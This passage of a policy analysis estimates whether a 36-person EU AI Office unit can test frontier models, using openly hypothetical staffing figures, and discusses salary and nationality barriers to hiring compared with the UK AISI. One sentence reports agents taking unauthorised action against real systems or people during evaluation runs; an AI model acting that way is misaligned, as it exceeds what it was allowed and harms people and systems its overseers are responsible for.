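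Whether 36 people are enough depends on how much testing they do themselves. If testing one model for one kind of risk takes five people six weeks, testing it for all four kinds of systemic risk named in the Commission's guidance takes 120 person-weeks. Working 44 weeks a year each, 36 people supply 1,584 person-weeks, enough to test 13 models a year if they do nothing else. If two people instead spend three weeks on each risk checking the developer's own evidence, each model takes 24 person-weeks, and the same unit could handle 66 models a year.

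These figures are invented, but the difference is probably realistic. A unit of this size could read every frontier developer's safety case and test a few models itself, but not while also investigating an attack involving hundreds of agents. Schwab and colleagues mention that AISI recorded 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people in ten evaluation runs, so a regulator should expect incidents to interrupt its routine work.

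Funding new posts doesn't ensure that suitable people will apply. In 2025 Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes, while technical staff at leading developers could earn millions. Applicants had to be EU citizens, and some took other jobs during the months-long selection process. Applications to be the AI Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reported the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, when enforcement began in August 2026.

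AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. It could pay more than normal British civil service rates and hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. At least two of the AI Office's staff moved there that year. The Commission could copy both rules for a few dozen specialist posts, at very little cost compared with a single fine under Article 101. It already relaxes the nationality rule for its scientific panel, whose members include Americans and Canadians, but they can't be on hand outside working hours when someone has to decide urgently whether to halt a model.
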